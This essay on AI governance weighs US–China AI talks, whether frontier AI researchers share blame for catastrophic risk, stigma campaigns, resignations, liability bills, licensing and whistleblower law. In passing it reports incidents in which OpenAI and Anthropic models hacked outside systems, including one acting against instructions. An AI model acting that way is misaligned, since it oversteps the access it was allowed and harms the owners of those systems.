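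Koonin prefers narrow agreements on uses that few people would defend, such as designing biological weapons with AI or attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons. He also wants the United States to keep its lead. His Hoover Institution colleague Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) and, Koonin reports, favours a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

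The United States and China have begun with much less. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue covers both risks and benefits, and the two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

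These steps resemble the start of a gradual path that Scher and colleagues sketch in an appendix. The path begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. The full limits on training and research would come only at the end.

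## Are individual AI researchers responsible for the danger?

The draft treaty's footnote about crimes against humanity assumes that people who knowingly build superintelligence deserve severe punishment. A government can regulate people without blaming them, as it does when it sets a speed limit, but long prison sentences and public shaming campaigns are justified only if the people they target are to blame. Even people who think AI could kill everyone disagree about whether AI researchers are to blame for the danger.

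### The argument over stigma

In a 2025 debate on LessWrong, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that critics should condemn the people who lead, staff, fund and defend the AI industry as evil. He wrote that people judge other people more readily than they judge abstract forces such as an arms race. In his view, a parent who says a company is endangering their children but won't condemn anyone who works there doesn't sound serious. He proposed shunning AI employees until they felt ashamed, then welcoming back those who exposed their former employers.

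He had explained in 2023 how stigma might slow AI. Researchers who were used to high status would move to fields such as cybersecurity or computer games. Investors would stay away, and so might suppliers, landlords and caterers. Legislators would find it easier to ban something the public already hated, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. One reader objected that AI is much more profitable than either, and compared it to a nuclear weapon that produces gold until it gets too large.

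Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, supports stigmatizing people who work on frontier AI. He doesn't want the stigma to extend to engineers who build self-driving cars, or to people who work with AI in order to stop it, because being associated with AI is different from being responsible for the danger. Miller largely agreed.

Others disliked the word "evil". One person replied with a story from the Talmud in which Berurya tells her husband to pray for an end to sins, not for the death of sinners. On this view, critics can tell researchers that their work is evil, but calling the researchers themselves evil makes it harder for them to change course. An Anthropic employee named Drake, who works on making models more capable, thought most people in his industry ranged from unremarkable to highly principled. He accepted that many might be guilty of negligence or wilful ignorance, which he considered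 a common human failing.

A commenter named Knight worried that shaming people would damage a small movement's credibility. Shaming meat-eaters may work in parts of India where most people are vegetarian, he argued, but elsewhere it forces onlookers to choose between the accuser and the accused. He would blame chief executives first, and pointed out that the suffragette Constance Lytton praised individual policemen and prison guards while condemning their leaders. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI and only need to learn that they are the majority. Even if most people do worry about AI, they may not think that a neighbour who works at Google is wicked.

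During the debate, an OpenAI researcher who works on alignment (making AI do what people intend) said that comparisons with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann did not make him want to talk to the people making them. His is only one reaction, but Miller's campaign would need to win over employees like him.

Stigma would also change which researchers stay in AI. Miller observed that the researchers who remain in other controversial fields are unusually stubborn and thick-skinned, because the rest left. If the same happened in AI, laboratories would lose many of the employees most likely to object to a dangerous project. Whether stigma helps therefore depends on whether enough people leave to slow the work, and on who replaces them.

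### "Someone else would do it"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 and began warning about the technology. He consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Silk, 2023, *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*).

A made-up example shows how far the excuse goes. Suppose a researcher adds 1% to a laboratory's progress, and a replacement would add 80% as much. If the researcher leaves, the laboratory loses:

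1% × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2%

If the researcher left, four-fifths of their contribution would happen anyway, and the laboratory would lose the other fifth. The AI industry as a whole would probably lose more, because if the laboratory hired a replacement from a rival, the rival would have to hire someone too, and the chain would end only when somebody joined from outside the field.

The excuse gets much weaker when many people leave together, because good replacements run out. Suppose the laboratory has 100 equally productive researchers:

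| Researchers who leave | Replacements | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One who is 80% as good | 0.2% |
| 30 | 30 who are 80% as good | 6% |
| 30 | 10 who are 80% as good, 20 who are 40% as good | 14% |
| 30 | None | 30% |

In the third row, each departure removes an average of 0.47%, more than twice as much as when one person leaves alone. Replacements could easily be this scarce at the top of the field, given that David Luan would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. But a laboratory might also fill the gaps with AI, and a mass resignation will probably slow it less as models get better at research.

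Researchers who would quit as a group may still stay because each doubts that the others would leave. An Anthropic researcher wrote on LessWrong that they would probably quit if large fractions of staff at other laboratories felt the same way, but did not think enough of them did. A conditional pledge might help, with each person promising to stop work only after, for example, 500 others had signed.

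Philosophers have long doubted that being replaceable excuses anyone. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only consequences matter, George should accept, but Williams thought this view ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

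Derek Parfit made a different objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter changed the outcome, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Competing AI laboratories could be in a similar position if each would build the same dangerous system without the others.

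### "My share is tiny"

A small share of a very large harm can still be large. If a laboratory's work adds one percentage point to the chance that eight billion people die, the expected loss is 80 million lives. If the risk rises in proportion to progress, a researcher who contributes 0.2% of the laboratory's progress accounts for 160,000 of those expected deaths.

This calculation only tests the excuse that one researcher's share is too small to matter, and the true figure could be far smaller. Slowing one laboratory slightly may change nothing if a rival is close behind, and researchers who think their employer makes AI safer would expect their work to save lives. But anyone who accepts the risk can't dismiss their part in it merely because 0.2% is small.

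Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people can be responsible for a harm they took part in even if their own actions made no difference to it. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and hardly any of them individually affected how much of the city burned. Kutz holds them accountable because each intentionally joined in what the group did.

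His principle helps to draw Habryka's line. A researcher who designs training methods for a frontier model shares the goal of building it, whereas an electrician who repairs the office lights probably doesn't. But unlike the airmen, who meant to destroy buildings, AI researchers don't mean to kill anyone. At most they share responsibility for a risk they ought to have foreseen, which is serious but not as serious as deliberate killing.

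### "I didn't know"

Employees of frontier AI developers can hardly claim they weren't warned of the danger. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

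But a researcher can hear a warning without believing it. One OpenAI employee in the LessWrong debates thought the danger from superintelligence was well worth worrying about, but that the odds of disaster in the next few decades were tiny, and he felt good about speeding up progress. If he is wrong, how much blame he deserves depends on how carefully he examined the arguments. Miller suspects that salaries of up to millions of dollars a year make people ignore their doubts. High pay is a good reason for employees to distrust their own conclusions, but it doesn't prove those conclusions wrong.

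Drake similarly thought it made little sense to judge people as if they shared their critics' predictions. He gave the example of those who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century without foreseeing what would follow. Another participant, Ben, replied that ignorance doesn't end responsibility. He said an honest employee who works hard for a company and then learns that it was a scam should help the victims. So an AI researcher who recognizes the danger late may deserve little blame for past work but still have a duty to warn others.

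### "I do more good inside"

This defence is often sincere. *Do you work at an AI lab?* urged laboratory staff to quit, but one reader who thought AI would probably kill everyone replied that they should stay. The reader argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care much less about the danger, and that staff who stayed might later help persuade their bosses to pause. Drake believed that his capabilities work at Anthropic reduced the overall risk, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake.

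Staff at several AI companies can't all be right that their own company is the most careful and should win the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, made this criticism when he resigned in September 2026. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

The defence is more convincing for people who test models or work on safety than for those who make models more capable. But even safety researchers may have to hold back in public. A Google DeepMind researcher explained on LessWrong that employees who went on podcasts and called for a halt might lose permission to give interviews, and thought this restriction was reasonable in exchange for influence. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, replied that such restraint gives officials the false impression that the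 scientists have things under control. He thought a researcher could probably do more good elsewhere than in a laboratory that imposed such a condition.

Some insiders can speak bluntly while still employed at Anthropic. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, publicly backed much of what Coxon said. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Employees who stay to have influence could make their reasoning easier to check by deciding in advance what would make them leave and telling a colleague.

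### When researchers have stopped or spoken out

Biologists had more success with a voluntary pause in the 1970s than Szilard had with physicists. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Laboratories appear to have complied.

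In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, and to keep postponing the riskiest ones. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be sued over an accident. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scientists' conclusions into guidelines in 1976 and could withhold money from laboratories that ignored them.

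The pause lasted about seven months and covered a short list of experiments, and hardly anyone lost a product or a large sum of money because of it. Most of the researchers worked at universities and could decide for themselves what to postpone. Employees of AI companies who sought a similar pause would be asking their employers to stop making the products they sell.

A protest by Google's staff changed what the company did for some years but did not stop the work they opposed. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and Google soon said it would not continue the contract, according to the Stanford AI Lab. The Pentagon carried on with other companies, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

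Protests at AI companies grew in 2026. In February, several safety researchers quit OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

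*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk then surged and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Nolan reports that, partly because of growing concern, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had hacked outside systems. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a much more powerful model. The hacking incidents alone were alarming enough to explain some of the response, so nobody can say how much the employees achieved.

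Coxon's resignation probably did more through publicity than through lost research. In the earlier example, one departure reduces a laboratory's research by a fraction of a per cent, but a credible insider can change what millions of people think. A strike would combine publicity with lost research. *Do you work at an AI lab?* proposes one to make companies drop capabilities research in favour of alignment, and suggests forming a union. One reader liked the idea but feared a union would put salaries ahead of survival.

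### Making executives and engineers personally liable

Several proposals would hold individuals to account through the law. Some would punish dishonesty about AI, while others would punish building it.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) models its proposal on a law Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. That law requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification is wilful. The paper argues that AI developers now report on their own safety tests without independent checks or personal liability for misleading the public. Under a similar AI law, an executive might have to certify that the company ran the tests it described and disclosed any dangerous results.

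Such a duty would be narrow enough for a court to enforce, but prosecutors would have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried for false certification under the 2002 law, blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Requiring executives to have outside experts check the tests would make that defence harder.

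Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose punishing the development of superintelligence itself, with a "corporate death penalty" for companies and a maximum sentence of 20 years for individuals. They compare the sentence for individuals to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some laboratory employees support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind.

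The bill's wording would worry any researcher who might go to prison under it. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which today's best models arguably do already. The separate pause on advanced AI is clearer because it applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors could define superintelligence more precisely when they reintroduce it.

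Others want prosecutors to use existing laws against the people in charge. Baker (2026) argues in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* that executives are failing to control a product they know is dangerous. Sanders (2026) said that an ordinary person who hacked websites would face prosecution and that the same standard must apply to AI chief executives. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) limits his case to executives who knowingly put the public at risk.

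Most serious crimes require intent or knowledge, so a chief executive whose model hacks a website against instructions hasn't committed the same crime as a person who hacks it deliberately. American law makes an exception for some public-welfare offences. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He had the authority to prevent the violation, and the government did not have to prove that he intended it. He was fined $250. Congress could write a similar offence for executives who fail to control their AI models, but a 20-year sentence on that basis would be much harder to defend.

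Under strict liability, a company must pay for the damage it causes even if it took care, so no one has to decide who was to blame. The Future of Life Institute (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which are subject to this rule. Victims would not have to prove negligence, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. Developers would have a financial reason to be careful, though no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

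### Professional duties

Engineers also have codes of ethics, and the Stanford AI Lab recommends those of the ACM and the IEEE, two professional associations for computing and engineering. A programmer needs neither association's approval to work, so breaking a code rarely ends a career. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) found that showing the ACM's code to students and professional developers made no detectable difference to how they said they would handle ethical problems at work.

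Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes giving such codes more force by requiring engineers to hold a licence before building commercial AI products. The profession would set technical and ethical standards and discipline its own members, as doctors do. An engineer could then refuse an order because they would lose their licence for obeying it. The company couldn't easily find a licensed replacement willing to do the same work, which would weaken the excuse that someone else would do it.

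But licensing would require the profession to agree on what counts as misconduct, and AI researchers disagree about whether training a more powerful model is reckless or admirable. Licensing seems more promising for specific failures, such as hiding a test result, than for deciding whether frontier development should continue.

### Protecting employees who warn the public

If researchers have a duty to warn, the law should at least protect them when they do. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and so risked nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show a gap in American law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but building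 a dangerous model may be legal.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, and she denies the allegation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove why she lost her job, which may discourage others from speaking.

Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed which whistleblowers it protects, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law's main protections cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a hidden danger may therefore have less protection than the safety staff. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal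 practices, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation or a security vulnerability to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager. Workers punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the bill in October 2026. A separate draft House bill, summarised by Rep. Trahan's office, also includes whistleblower protections.

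Coxon told the public, which is different from reporting to a regulator or complaining to a manager. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that American law protects workers based on whom they tell instead of what they warn about, which leaves them exposed if they choose the wrong audience. AI companies have a reasonable objection to unlimited protection, because an employee could publish model weights or instructions for a weapon and call it a warning. Congress could protect public statements about risks while still punishing the release of dangerous technical details.

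### When blame should become a legal duty

Moral blame is a poor guide to what the law should forbid. A researcher who lawfully improves a training method may be complicit in Kutz's sense, but a court would struggle to determine how much danger that person added. A fair criminal law has to define the forbidden act in advance, and the US Constitution bars Congress from punishing people for work that was legal when they did it. The case for personal liability is much stronger when someone falsifies a safety test, knowingly disables a safeguard, or trains a model after the government has forbidden it, because that person knows what they are doing and could choose not to.

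Senior executives should generally have heavier duties than researchers, because executives decide what to train and when to stop. But if the rules applied only to executives, a researcher who secretly broke a ban would escape punishment. If a government has clearly banned a project, it can fairly expect everyone who knowingly works on it to obey the ban.

Public shaming has none of these limits and can turn into harassment. Miller rejects violence but predicted that strong stigma could make landlords refuse to rent to AI researchers and parents disown them. Families would suffer for an employee's choices, and a crowd can't easily tell a safety researcher from someone racing to build a more powerful model. Many papers and model reports also name their contributors. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist.

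Campaigns against animal research suggest that intimidation can make individual researchers quit without ending the work. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up experiments on monkeys after activists harassed his family and tried to firebomb a colleague's home. The university continued its primate research, and Congress passed a harsher law against attacks on laboratories that November.

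Governments could put researchers at greater risk of harassment by compiling lists of them. A licensing board or treaty inspectorate would need names, employers and perhaps home addresses, and a leak would give harassers that information. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing the names of licensed companies and responsible executives but keeping ordinary staff records confidential.
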